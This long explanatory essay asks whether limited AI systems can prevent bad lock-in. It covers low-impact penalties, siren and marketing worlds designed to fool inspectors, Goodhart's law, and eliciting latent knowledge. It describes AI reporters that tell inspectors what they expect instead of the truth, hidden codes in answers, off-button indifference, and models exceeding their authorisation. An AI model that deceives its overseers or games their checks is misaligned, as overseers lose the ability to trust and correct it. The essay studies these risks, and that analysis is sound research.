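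Caution is even less useful in Armstrong's case, because the AI cannot block one design without helping the other. If it gives the northern system a five per cent chance of being terrible and the southern one an eight per cent chance, it would reject both under the one per cent rule but still have to build somewhere. It has to compare the two, and small errors in its judgment could reverse their ranking.

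### Acting once and standing guard

The argument applies very differently to an AI that carries out one pivotal act and shuts down. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the work of the uploaded researchers might determine whether a later AI achieves almost all the value it could or almost none. The limited AI that made the uploads possible would take no part in that work. The researchers and everyone else would have to tell good futures from terrible ones, and the limited AI would bear little if any responsibility if they chose badly.

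But an AI's influence may not end when its task does. Armstrong points out that an AI might release swarms of tiny machines even for a task as small as copying a strawberry. It then has to decide who, if anyone, may use them. A government with sole control of the machines might be able to ignore everyone else forever. The AI's makers could order it to destroy everything it built, but only if they think of this in advance and don't need any of it to keep the peace.

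The AI also has to shut down. One approach is to make it indifferent to whether people switch it off, so it has no reason to resist. Armstrong notes that such an AI has no reason to help them switch it off either, and might melt down the off-button to make a commemorative coin.

Even if the AI stays off, something has to stop people from building unsafe AI for as long as the reflection lasts. Human inspectors might manage this for a few decades, but if the reflection lasted ten thousand years, the makers would be tempted to leave the job to a machine. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes one example of standing protection, an "AI immune system" with emitters that disable equipment running rogue AI.

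A guard like that might only stop rogue AI. If people voted to have technicians engineer them into contentment, the guard would do nothing, because no one involved would be running rogue AI. It would be working as designed, and the fault would lie with anyone who had assumed that it protected against every permanent disaster.

The narrow job becomes harder when the reflection is supposed to end. Suppose that after four thousand years a large majority decides what future it wants and asks the guard to let it build a far more powerful AI to bring that future about. These people may have reasoned carefully, or one faction may have spent two centuries manipulating the others. A guard that always refuses would prevent humanity from ever acting on its conclusions, while one that always agrees would let the first faction to win a large majority make its views permanent. To grant some requests and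 refuse others, the guard has to tell them apart, which is premise 3 again.

Even with written rules, a limited AI may still have to judge some cases itself. Armstrong's favourite historical example of a case that the rules left undecided is the secession of the southern states before the American Civil War. The Constitution seemed to forbid secession but didn't make clear whether the president could prevent it, and two presidents responsible for upholding it reached different answers. James Buchanan concluded that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to stop it. Abraham Lincoln, who succeeded him within months, claimed war powers and stopped it.

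A standing guard also has more chances to be wrong. If it faced one such decision every century for 10,000 years, it would make a hundred decisions. If it is right 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of making no mistakes is only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance is about 90 per cent. Mistakes that people can reverse matter less than this calculation implies. But a determined faction could keep trying until it found a weakness, so the guard might be wrong more often than once in a hundred decisions.

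### Does the argument prove too much?

People don't have a full account of their values either. If only someone with such an account can tell a good future from a terrible one, the ten billion people in MacAskill's long reflection can't do it, at least until they finish. Neither can engineers who want to skip the reflection and build a more ambitious AI that brings about a good future directly. The argument would then count against every plan and give no reason to prefer one to another. The doubts Dale and Saad discuss about whether evolution gave people reliable values would make the problem worse.

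Premise 4 must therefore require something less than complete knowledge. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Armstrong denies that there is a "true essence of human value" to find. He thinks people have pieces of values, formed in situations they have lived through or imagined, and that these pieces often contradict one another. Nobody has defined "flourishing" well enough to cover every strange future an AI might create.

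People have extended their values anyway. Armstrong's example is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The men who wrote the declaration didn't intend this, and later generations had no complete theory of equality, but he thinks those generations reached it by a fairly straight route. He says such extensions can also fail, and only experience will show how difficult they are for an AI.

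Premise 4 could instead require the AI to be able to extend human values about as well as people can. The argument would then no longer count equally against everyone, because people have some advantages over a guard. They argue with one another, live with the results of their decisions, and are eventually replaced by children who disagree with them. A guard whose makers fixed its concepts at the start has none of these advantages. If some choices about value create an answer where none existed, as Carlsmith suspects, people may also be entitled to make choices that a machine can't make for them.

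This version is more plausible, but it doesn't show that every limited AI would fail. An AI without a full account of human values might still extend them as well as an ordinary person does, though this would have to be tested for each AI. The long history of slavery shows that people may also be worse judges than the comparison suggests. And if there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what people want, people have no special authority about it.

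The argument also does not address what would happen without the limited AI. If the alternative is that an unsafe AGI kills everyone, a limited AI that stops the AGI but later allows a bad lock-in has given humanity a chance it would not have had. The argument is strongest against a plan in which the limited AI stays in power for thousands of years and nobody can correct it.

People who want to keep the strategy, or repair it, have six main replies:

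- Those who rely on **bounded tasks** deny premise 1, because an AI with small enough side effects would not determine who controls the future.
- Those who would **rule out only the worst** deny premise 4, because an AI might recognise a terrible future without knowing much about what makes one good.
- Those who favour **deference to people** deny premise 3, because the AI could supply the information and people could tell the futures apart.
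- Those who would **keep the future open** also deny premise 3, because a guard could enforce rules against irreversible steps without judging where each step leads.
- Those who work on **value extrapolation** deny premise 5, because they hope to build an AI that can extend human values to unfamiliar situations.
- Those who appeal to **idealised judges** also deny premise 5, because the AI could get the missing knowledge by working out what better-informed people would conclude.

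## How much of human values a limited task requires

The argument about lock-in assumes that engineers could build an AI that knows little about human values but still does a bounded task safely. Armstrong doubts this. If he is wrong, a safe limited AI will be easier to build but less able to judge anything beyond its task.

### Two identical strawberries

Yudkowsky's best-known bounded task is to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Nobody today can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that succeeded would have to be extremely capable. Success would also show that its makers had got it to pursue the goal they meant, instead of some easier goal that also fits the word "strawberry". If everyone were still alive when it stopped, the makers would have shown that a very powerful machine can leave the rest of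 the world alone. They could then add human values, perhaps by telling it to act on what moral philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought.

Armstrong agrees that an AI which passed this test would probably be aligned, but he doubts that it could pass without human values. The AI has to get its atoms from somewhere, so "nothing else" can only mean nothing large or dangerous, and he thinks "large" and "dangerous" make no sense apart from what people care about.

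Suppose the AI notices that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If it measures effects by how much mass they move, killing every human is trivial compared with that shift, so it might kill everyone to keep the planets on course. People have almost the opposite priorities. They don't mind which couples happen to meet and which children are born as a result, but they care a great deal about smaller things, such as their savings.

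One commenter replied that people do care about chaotic effects such as the weather, and leave them to luck only because they can't control them. A powerful AI that wanted to knock an apple off a table might find that running a fan would work, but only by changing the path of a hurricane. The AI would then face a harder moral problem than a person with the same fan. Armstrong answered that people would still be mostly indifferent to changes that preserve the general pattern, such as the same weather arriving six days late. That is plausible, but the AI would have to know which patterns people want to preserve.

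Other critics think the strawberry task is a poor model of what humanity needs. About 1.8 people die every second, and an AI that cared about them might refuse to stop once it had made the strawberries. So getting a powerful AI to do nothing beyond that task could be harder than getting it to carry out a useful pivotal act.

### Big effects and bad effects

Yudkowsky agrees with part of Armstrong's case. In *Value laden*, he imagines an AI that has to cure cancer without important side effects. It probably doesn't matter if the cure raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, but it matters a lot if it raises serotonin by 5 per cent and changes the patient's emotional state. An AI could learn what each chemical does by studying the body, but it wouldn't learn from this which changes matter to people. People call both kinds of knowledge "common sense", so they may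 wrongly expect an AI that acquires one to acquire the other.

He would avoid the problem by having the AI minimise side effects of every kind and check any that remain with its operators. He hopes that "big effect" is a simpler idea than "bad effect", even though it covers more. Similarly, a library that contains every possible book is easier to describe than one that contains only a particular book, because nobody has to specify the book.

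But the simple definitions of a big effect fail in strange ways. Yudkowsky's article *Low impact* gives several examples:

- The AI could count how many things it affects. But every action, even switching a transistor, has some tiny influence on everything within reach, so all actions get the same score and the penalty changes nothing. A weaker AI wouldn't notice these influences, so the penalty might work throughout training and fail later.
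- It could add up how far atoms move from where they would have been if it had done nothing. Since any action eventually disturbs the whole weather system, a deliberate hurricane would add very little to the total.
- An AI that cured cancer while trying to change the world as little as possible might kill enough people to keep the death rate level.
- Two AIs that share a task might each calculate that the other would finish the job alone. Each would then conclude that it had almost no effect, however much they changed together. Armstrong was the first to notice this problem.

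Engineers could exempt whatever follows from completing the task, so that the AI doesn't stop people from noticing that their cars are pink. But if the AI used self-replicating paint, the spread of the paint would also follow from completing the task. To exempt one consequence and forbid the other, the engineers seem to need to distinguish good effects from bad ones, which they were trying to avoid. Yudkowsky hopes for a more abstract way to separate the two but doesn't have one.

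Pivotal acts make this worse because they are meant to have an enormous effect. A low-impact AI that had just saved humanity might try to restore the earlier probability of disaster. Yudkowsky thinks a good measure of impact could be useful even if it can't solve this problem by itself. The operators might list the few large effects they want, or they might have the AI report every large effect of a plan, in order of size, and judge the plan themselves.

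### Attainable utility preservation

The best-developed attempt to limit impact without specifying human values is attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Instead of measuring how much the world changes, it measures how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as:

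*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action the AI is considering, and *a*₀ is usually doing nothing. *R* is the reward for the task. Each *Q*ᵢ is how well the AI could expect to do at one of the other goals if it pursued that goal from then on. The penalty adds up the changes in these abilities, counting gains as well as losses. SCALE is commonly the total of these abilities after doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

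Suppose an AI has to paint some cars pink and can use either spray guns or self-replicating paint, which is faster. The engineers choose three other goals that have nothing to do with cars or human welfare. With invented figures:

| | Do nothing | Spray guns | Self-replicating paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Ability to stay switched on | 20 | 19 | 35 |
| Ability to see blue pixels | 20 | 18 | 45 |
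| Ability to stack boxes | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Penalty divided by scale | 0 | 3/50 = 0.06 | 55/50 = 1.1 |

Without a penalty, the AI chooses the self-replicating paint. If λ is 10, the spray guns score 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 and the paint scores 12 − 11 = 1, so it chooses the spray guns. The AI doesn't need to be told that flooding the world with paint is bad. Self-replicating machines would help it do almost anything, so the danger can be measured as a large gain in its ability even to stack boxes.

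In this example, the AI uses the dangerous paint if λ is below about 1.9 and does nothing if λ is above about 167. The engineers can choose from a wide range of values in between, but only because the example's figures are favourable. If the task itself required a large increase in the AI's power, as a pivotal act might, a penalty strong enough to prevent misuse could also prevent the task.

According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method made agents cautious but still effective in small grid worlds, even when the other goals were random. This is evidence against the claim that an AI needs human values to avoid side effects, though very few side effects are possible in a grid world.

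Armstrong thinks that no AI can have a low impact in full generality without values. In the discussion under *How much can value learning be disentangled*, he argued that any useful thing an AI does is the worst thing it could have done according to some possible set of goals. A defender of the method replied that the same reasoning would prove friendly AI impossible, since no action is friendly by every possible standard. The defender added that the engineers can choose the goals, and that a broad set of simple ones should be enough because power helps with nearly all of them. Armstrong answered that people need their values to decide which goals are reasonable to include, though he said he was relying more on experience than on a full formal argument. He also thought low impact would be easier to define for an AI with physical limits and values closer to ours. The defender's argument is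 stronger for something like paint, where the danger comes from the AI gaining power.

But the method offers little protection against lock-in. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the method protects the agent's own options. If technicians engineered everyone into contentment, the AI might be just as able to look at blue pixels as before. An AI acting as a guard has a further problem, because the method compares its actions with doing nothing. If the technicians would have gone ahead without the AI, letting them go ahead counts as doing nothing, and the penalty is zero.

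Overman and Bayati list three other limitations. The AI has to calculate how well it could do at every extra goal, the method gives no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often the AI will do something harmful. In their own version, overseers, which may be weaker AI models, score each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious default action. A controller raises λ after each failure and lowers it after each safe action. With a target of one failure in 20 and a step size of 1, a failure raises λ by 0.95 and a safe action lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 safe actions to reverse the increase from one failure.

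Overman and Bayati tested this on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, where the weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with hostile aims. They also used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that tracks unethical behaviour, where the agent committed far fewer ethical violations and still earned its rewards. In both tests the failure rate came close to the target.

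These tests are much more realistic than the grid worlds, but the new version uses more human judgment, because someone has to say what counts as a violation before the controller can respond to one. The guarantee also concerns the average over a long run of actions, and it assumes that enough caution will eventually prevent harm. This is useful for mistakes that people can survive and correct. But the first failure might be a permanent lock-in, and raising λ afterwards wouldn't help.

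### Acting only when an action is clearly acceptable

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, proposed in the comments on Armstrong's argument that an AI could know enough about human values to avoid anything even borderline unacceptable, without knowing enough to run the world. Given a trolley problem, in which someone must choose whom a runaway tram will kill, the AI would find neither option obviously acceptable and leave the decision to its supervisor. It could still do everyday tasks that pose no such dilemma, such as making tea.

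Armstrong replied that even making tea involves trade-offs, and that an AI that could tell which ones people accept would already know so much about their preferences that "very little remains to define full alignment".

Byrnes thought this confused two different jobs. If Alice tells her assistant to help where possible, avoid anything she would find catastrophic and do nothing when in doubt, a careful person could do that by watching her and asking questions. But if she instead tells the assistant to turn her preferences into a formula and maximize it in every possible situation, however bizarre, one mistake in the formula could be disastrous. He also distinguished learning what people accept from caring about it. An AI might need to watch more videos to learn a more complicated set of social norms, but he didn't think its makers would have to work harder to make it follow them.

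Armstrong then asked what such an AI would do if its actions decided which of two AGI designs people used, the case behind the northern and southern chip factories. Byrnes answered with a fuller design:

1. The AI acts only if the action passes every test on a list. For example, it must look less than 1 per cent like "I'm causing destruction" and less than 1 per cent like "the supervisor wouldn't like this".
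2. If no action passes, the AI does nothing, which its makers have fixed as always acceptable. People are responsible for keeping it away from jobs where hesitation is dangerous, such as driving a car.
3. To avoid being paralysed forever, the AI can look for evidence that a doubtful action is acceptable after all, mainly by asking its supervisor.
4. So that it can't word the question to get the answer it wants, it only presses a button that sends its data to the supervisor. The supervisor inspects the data and can change what the AI treats as acceptable.

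If an AI like this wanted to solve global warming and found a plan that would also put the world in an unfamiliar state, it would stop and ask. Byrnes said he hadn't thought the design through very far and invited people to point out flaws.

Another commenter pointed out that an AI searching for plans that pass a handwritten list of tests will tend to find plans that pass the list but violate something nobody thought to write down. The commenter argued that the tests are useful only if the AI doesn't use them to generate its plans.

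Yudkowsky suggested a more restrictive approach to learning concepts. Shown that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't, an AI might conclude that the category is all odd numbers. A conservative AI would include only the odd numbers from 3 to 19. Likewise, it would make burritos very similar to those it had seen, so it would not have to learn separately about poisonous ones. This should work well for burritos, but no one has lived in a society of copied minds or in any of the other futures people might want to choose, so all of those futures would lie outside the range of the AI's examples.

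The larger difficulty with Byrnes's design is that he tells people not to use the AI where inaction is dangerous, but a pivotal act makes sense only because inaction is dangerous. Almost any pivotal act would also look more than 1 per cent like pushing the world into uncharted territory, so the AI would have to ask permission to do what its makers built it for, and they would have to judge the consequences themselves. This may be the right arrangement, but the design makes the AI safer without making it any better at recognising a good future.

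A third commenter accepted that a safe AI has to engage with human values, but thought it might be easier to recognise that an effect is morally neutral than that it is an improvement. Armstrong replied that an action can be neutral overall because its good and bad effects balance, and the AI can't weigh them without knowing about both. For example, a factory might spoil a village's view but give half the village jobs. The commenter's point still holds where every separate effect is negligible, as when someone asks for a pink car and gets one, but no proposal for the whole future of humanity will have only negligible effects.

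### How much common sense contains

Alignment researchers have had a similar dispute about an AI that automates scientific research. One side holds that such an AI needs only the morality of an ordinary person. An average human can do science without causing a catastrophe, even though nobody would make that person a benevolent ruler of the universe. Existing AI systems already seem to know that someone who asks for coffee isn't asking them to steal it. An AI about to do something terrible to people would also know that they would object and resist, which is much of what it needs to understand.

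The other side thinks this asks for much more than it seems. An AI that really cared about common-sense morality, and applied it reliably at superhuman levels of ability, might be safe to leave in charge of almost everything. One participant guessed that nearly all the complexity of human values lies in the common-sense part. On this view, a safe limited AI would hardly be limited, because a safe AI scientist is already perhaps 90 per cent of the way to being a benevolent ruler.

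The same participant doubted that the average person is a good example of safety. Ordinary people do well in familiar surroundings, but "science" can include building nuclear weapons or AGI. People with strong moral views also aren't always humble about them. A father who beats his son for minor sins may feel no uncertainty, and an AI trained to act morally might assume that anyone who tried to correct it was trying to trick it.

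Even if common sense contains nine-tenths of human values, the missing tenth could include most of what matters for lock-in. Common sense developed around things like coffee, theft and children, and it offers very little guidance on whether a person survives as a copy with fading memories. An AI might therefore need almost all of human values to do its task safely and still be unable to choose between the northern and southern factories. Armstrong replies that a powerful AI also has to cope with unfamiliar situations during the task, if only to avoid them. How convincing this is depends on the task, because an AI that copies strawberries in a sealed laboratory will meet far fewer such situations than one that disarms every rival AI project on Earth.

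How much information about human values an AI needs also depends on its abilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes this point mathematically for agents that maximise a stand-in for what people really want. A sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information about the real goal. If the agent's abilities are limited enough, even a modest amount of information lets it improve on the present level of performance. This supports building limited systems, but a pivotal act may require abilities well above the safe level.

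The result concerns maximisers, and engineers might build another kind of AI. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts that an AI which optimises the long-term future extremely hard would need almost exactly the right values. He thinks an AI that applies rules to its own actions can tolerate more error. An AI with a rule against lying checks whether it would be lying now, and refuses even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. It doesn't need a theory of what a world with the right number of lies would look like. Carlsmith admits that an AI with a difficult goal may look for the nearest strategy its rules don't forbid.

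Shah made a related point against Armstrong, that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal of knowledge about human values, possibly more than Shah had himself. He agreed that any realistic safe AI would contain some such knowledge, but he saw no reason to build in all of human values, including how they apply to exotic philosophical cases. He thought the AI could instead do what a well-meaning human assistant would do.

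An AI can know what people want and still not do it. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it sometimes goes beyond what its users have authorised. This failure to obey limits would be little evidence of how well the model understands human values. Even if the company fixed the fault completely, the model might still not know which factory to build.

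## Futures selected because they look good

Suppose the limited AI judges ordinary futures correctly 99 times out of 100. If good futures are rare, most of the futures it approves could still be bad. Its accuracy on ordinary futures is also weak evidence of how well it would judge one that somebody designed to impress it.

### A million candidates

Take 1,000,000 possible futures, of which 1,000 are good. The AI passes 99 per cent of the good ones and 1 per cent of the rest:

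| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Approved by the AI | 990 | 9,990 |

Only 9 per cent of the futures the AI approves are good. Similarly, when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, most of those who test positive don't have it.

Extra checks can correct accidental mistakes. A second judge with the same error rates, whose mistakes were independent of the first judge's, would pass about 980 of the 990 good futures and 100 of the 9,990 bad ones. A third such judge would pass about 970 good futures and one bad one. Real judges that had learned from the same people would probably share many mistakes, so each extra check would help less.

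Suppose we add ten terrible futures whose designers have studied the AI and know what earns a high score. The AI scores every future from 0 to 100 and approves anything above 80. The best ordinary future scores 97, while the designed ones all score at least 99. If the AI chose at random among the 10,990 futures it now approves, it would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of choosing a designed one, but if it chose the future with the highest score, it would certainly choose a designed one.

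Ten futures in a million barely change the AI's accuracy. Anyone who tested it on a random sample would still find it right 99 per cent of the time, and would have no warning of what would happen when it chose the future it rated highest.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In Armstrong's original example, people restrict a secretly malicious superintelligent AI to designing future worlds and showing them to people, with a plan for bringing each one about. If people approve a world, the AI must carry out the plan honestly. It can still choose which worlds to show them, but nothing else.

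Armstrong describes a siren world, a future designed to look good, that he thinks would fool him. At first it looks complicated and frightening, but hints at something worth understanding. As he studies it, it seems to confirm ideas about a worthwhile life that he had never been able to put into words. Whenever he has a doubt, he looks further and finds a beautiful answer. He could happily spend years looking. The world contains suffering the whole time, but at a level of complexity his mind will never reach.

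This works because any inspection is far simpler than a whole world. Armstrong counts everything the inspectors might do as part of the inspection, including any schemes to find out what the world is really like. If they add an automated check before anyone looks, the AI will design a world that passes the check and then looks good to the inspector.

The argument doesn't need a malicious AI. If siren worlds are possible, a computer that searched every possible future for the one people would most approve of would eventually find a siren world, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

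Armstrong accepts that there may be many more good worlds that score well than siren worlds, since a siren world needs machinery to hide its suffering. But he thinks the search would then find a "marketing world", in which everything exists to impress the inspector. He imagines two superintelligences, one that looks after happy, independent people and one that controls lifelike puppets. If both know in advance how an inspector will score their worlds, the second has the advantage, because it can make its puppets do whatever scores best, while happy people don't spend all day showing that they are happy.

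A commenter on Armstrong's post agreed that a world with a very high score could be terrible, but saw no reason to think it more likely to be terrible than a world with a fairly high score. Whether it is more likely depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Goodhart's law

Armstrong's worry is a case of Goodhart's law, which began as a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. People usually quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways in which this can happen. Suppose a basketball coach chooses players by height:

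- Regressional Goodhart: height is only part of what makes a good player, so the tallest candidate probably isn't the best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also uses this example.
- Extremal Goodhart: at extreme heights the usual connection breaks down. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart: the coach tries to improve the team by giving everyone high heels, which raises their height and makes them play worse.
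- Adversarial Goodhart: candidates find out how the coach chooses and lie about their height.

The regressional kind is impossible to avoid with an imperfect measure, but it often does little harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) worked out how much in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They write the score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is how good something really is and *ξ* is the judge's error. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero and *G* varies more than the error, then for a high threshold *m*:

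average *G* when *M* is above *m* ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is the variance of *G*, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. If *a* is 4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, the best-scoring futures are on average about 80 per cent as good as the threshold suggests. A higher score still means a better future on average, so the commenter would be right. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign", although the correlation between score and quality approaches zero among the very highest scores.

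The result is much worse in their other example, where very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where *G* is low. The average value of *G* above the threshold *m* is roughly (*η*/*m*)^(*b* − 1), where *η* is the smallest possible error and *b* now measures how quickly large errors become rare. If *η* is 1 and *b* is 3, a threshold of 10 gives an average of 0.01, and a threshold of 20 gives 0.0025. The worst possible value of *G* in this example is zero, so a more demanding judge gets an average result closer to the worst. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law "strong" when further optimisation does harm, as it does here, and "weak" when further optimisation is merely useless.

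Neither calculation includes an adversary, who would have every reason to create the second pattern. The designers of the ten terrible futures looked for the AI's largest errors and used them to make the futures it should most have rejected look good.

### When the AI only screens

A guard that only checks other people's proposals can still face this problem, because the proposers can do the searching. Its rare mistakes add up over thousands of years of decisions, and a determined faction can make them add up much faster. If the faction submitted 300 versions of a terrible plan, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being approved by mistake, it would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

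Regressional errors affect every screen, even when all the proposers are honest. Extremal errors become likely when people propose societies unlike any the guard has learned about, as they probably would after thousands of years of reflection. Causal errors matter less at first, because the guard only chooses among proposals and does nothing to raise their scores. But the proposers might raise those scores by changing whatever the guard measures.

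The adversarial kind is the greatest danger. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent learns which measure a regulator uses and arranges for its own goal to coincide with the regulator's errors. Suppose a laboratory discovers that the guard overrates any society whose residents smile a lot. It fills its proposal with smiling residents and adds a clause that puts the laboratory in charge forever. By favoring proposals with more smiles, the guard also favors the clause. Smiles and rule by a laboratory are linked only in the proposals this laboratory submits, not across all possible societies.

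Experiments with weak systems may not reveal this danger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models optimising their answers for a reward model, a learned stand-in for a better judge. It warned that the language models it tested were not powerful enough to manipulate the judge actively, and that its results might no longer hold once models could.

### Telling *1984* from the Culture

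Another commenter on Armstrong's post thought he was making an easy problem look hard. The commenter argued that someone who has read George Orwell's *1984* and Iain Banks's Culture novels can tell which society has more liberty. That takes only part of a human brain, so a program that did it would be simpler than one that did everything a brain does. The commenter also thought it would be odd if engineers could build a superintelligence but couldn't explain liberty to it. On this view, anyone who means different things by "utopia" and "attractive dystopia" must think they could tell the two apart, given enough relevant information.

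Others replied that engineers don't always solve the simpler problem first. For instance, they might copy the brain of a person who had no concept of liberty. Someone also pointed out that novelists create worlds for readers to understand. The commenter then offered North Korea and New Zealand, which nobody created for readers. These are better examples, but outsiders can learn about North Korea from people who have escaped, whereas the inspector of a siren world sees only what its designer chooses to reveal.

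The commenter is probably right that engineers could teach an AI the difference between a free society and one full of puppets. An inspector who knew that the residents were puppets would reject the world. The hard part is finding out whether they are puppets, so the condition "given enough relevant information" is a large concession.

An inspector would also have too little time to check everyone, since spending one minute on each of 10 billion residents would take about 19,000 years. If 1 per cent of the residents were secretly miserable, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If only one in a million were miserable, which is still 10,000 people, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent. Sampling could therefore rule out widespread misery if the inspector chose the residents and could tell how they really felt, but a siren world's designer would prevent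 that.

### Searching less hard

Armstrong's remedy is a milder search, in which people take the first world that seems pretty good, or choose at random among the acceptable ones, rather than look for the best possible world. In his example, one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search through 10^110 worlds would find about 10 billion acceptable ones, with a 1 in 10 billion chance of including a siren or marketing world. A much smaller search would find nothing good, and a much larger one would likely include siren or marketing worlds.

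Nobody could examine that many worlds, so he also suggested limiting the choice to realistic ones. People might face 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on each of 25 AIs. This gives about 33 million possible futures, probably too few to include a marketing world by chance. He added the condition that none of the AIs can be trying to score well with the inspectors.

Choosing at random from the approved futures among the million candidates nearly eliminates the danger from the ten designed ones, but it leaves a 91 per cent chance of choosing an ordinary bad future. Random choice works much better when combined with the three independent judges. Even if the designed futures fooled all three, they would make up only ten of the 981 futures that remained, and a random choice would be good almost 99 per cent of the time.

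Milder search works when deceptive plans are a small minority, but a guard cannot control which plans are submitted. The guard may also have fewer than 981 futures to choose from. If four laboratories each submit a plan and one plan is a siren world, a random choice has a 25 per cent chance of selecting it.

### Asking where a proposal came from

The guard could also investigate how people arrived at a proposal. Ten years of public debate would offer few chances to select a plan that the guard mistakenly rates highly. If a computer chose the same plan from a trillion alternatives because it scored highest, the score would be much weaker evidence that the plan is good. The guard would need to know what the proposers were selecting for, how many versions they discarded, and whether they could test plans on a copy of the guard.

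Garrabrant suggests keeping a second measure in reserve, so that a proposal selected using one measure can be checked using the other. People who test machine-learning systems similarly set aside data that wasn't used in training. He also suggests keeping the measures secret, though he doubts that this would work against a superintelligence. Secrecy would be difficult for a long-serving guard in any case, because proposers would learn something about its standards from every decision it announced.

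A powerful adversary could forge a proposal's history as well as its contents. Even an accurate history is only partly reassuring, because a search can find a marketing world without anyone intending to deceive. But if a guard learned that a proposal had been selected by an enormous search, it would at least have a reason for suspicion that it could not get from the score.

### What the AI knows but doesn't report

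To predict where a proposal would lead, the AI might have to work out facts that a human inspector would miss. It could then know that the residents were puppets and still report that they were happy, if its training had rewarded it for saying what the inspector would conclude. Getting an AI to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published a long report on the problem in 2021. The announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, described the main difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's. The report itself warned that "some futures look great on camera but are actually catastrophically bad," in a passage quoted in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

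ARC's standard example is a diamond in a room with a camera. An AI called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. Its internal state may contain the information that a thief has taken the diamond and put a false picture in front of the lens. Engineers train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions using that internal information. They want a "direct translator", which would answer that the diamond is gone, but they might get a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and answers that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answers whenever the person watching is right, so the engineers can't tell them apart using only cases they can check.

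ARC invited solutions in early 2022. As *ELK prize results* recounts, it received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000. It tested each idea by looking for any conceivable way in which a human simulator could still win:

- Reward the reporter when its answers vary between worlds that look identical on camera. A human simulator could get the reward by varying its answers at random.
- Reward the reporter when its answers are useful to another AI. It could hide a code in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.
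- Penalise the reporter for changing its answer sharply when the world has changed only slightly. A thief who raises the false picture in a tenth of a second does almost the same thing as one who is slightly slower, but only the slower one appears on camera, so a human simulator's answer would jump. However, the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too.

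ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case. A counterexample therefore shows that an idea could fail, but the idea might still work on the systems that engineers build.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose engineers train an AI to judge whether computer code is correct, and every label they give it is right. The AI might learn to identify correct code or to predict what a human engineer would call correct. The two differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training included no such code. The theorem covers any training method that depends only on behaviour and does not favour some equally capable systems over others. Such a method cannot guarantee an honest AI if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training. If the evaluator also makes mistakes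 during training, in a pattern the AI can learn, every fully capable AI will copy them.

The theorem doesn't give the probability that training with perfect feedback produces the dishonest version. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies that found signals inside language models that help predict whether a statement is true, even when the model's text is misleading.

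Harris and colleagues instead told the model how unreliable its evaluator was. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct, and the training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each training example carried a label giving the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. It accepted wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels. But three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement. In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, the method raised the score from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, still below the 82.0 per cent the model scored before any biased training.

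These results are encouraging for flaws that engineers can describe. The researchers knew what to write in the label because they had introduced the flaw themselves. Nobody could write a label for the flaw that made a siren world look good, because nobody would have noticed it.

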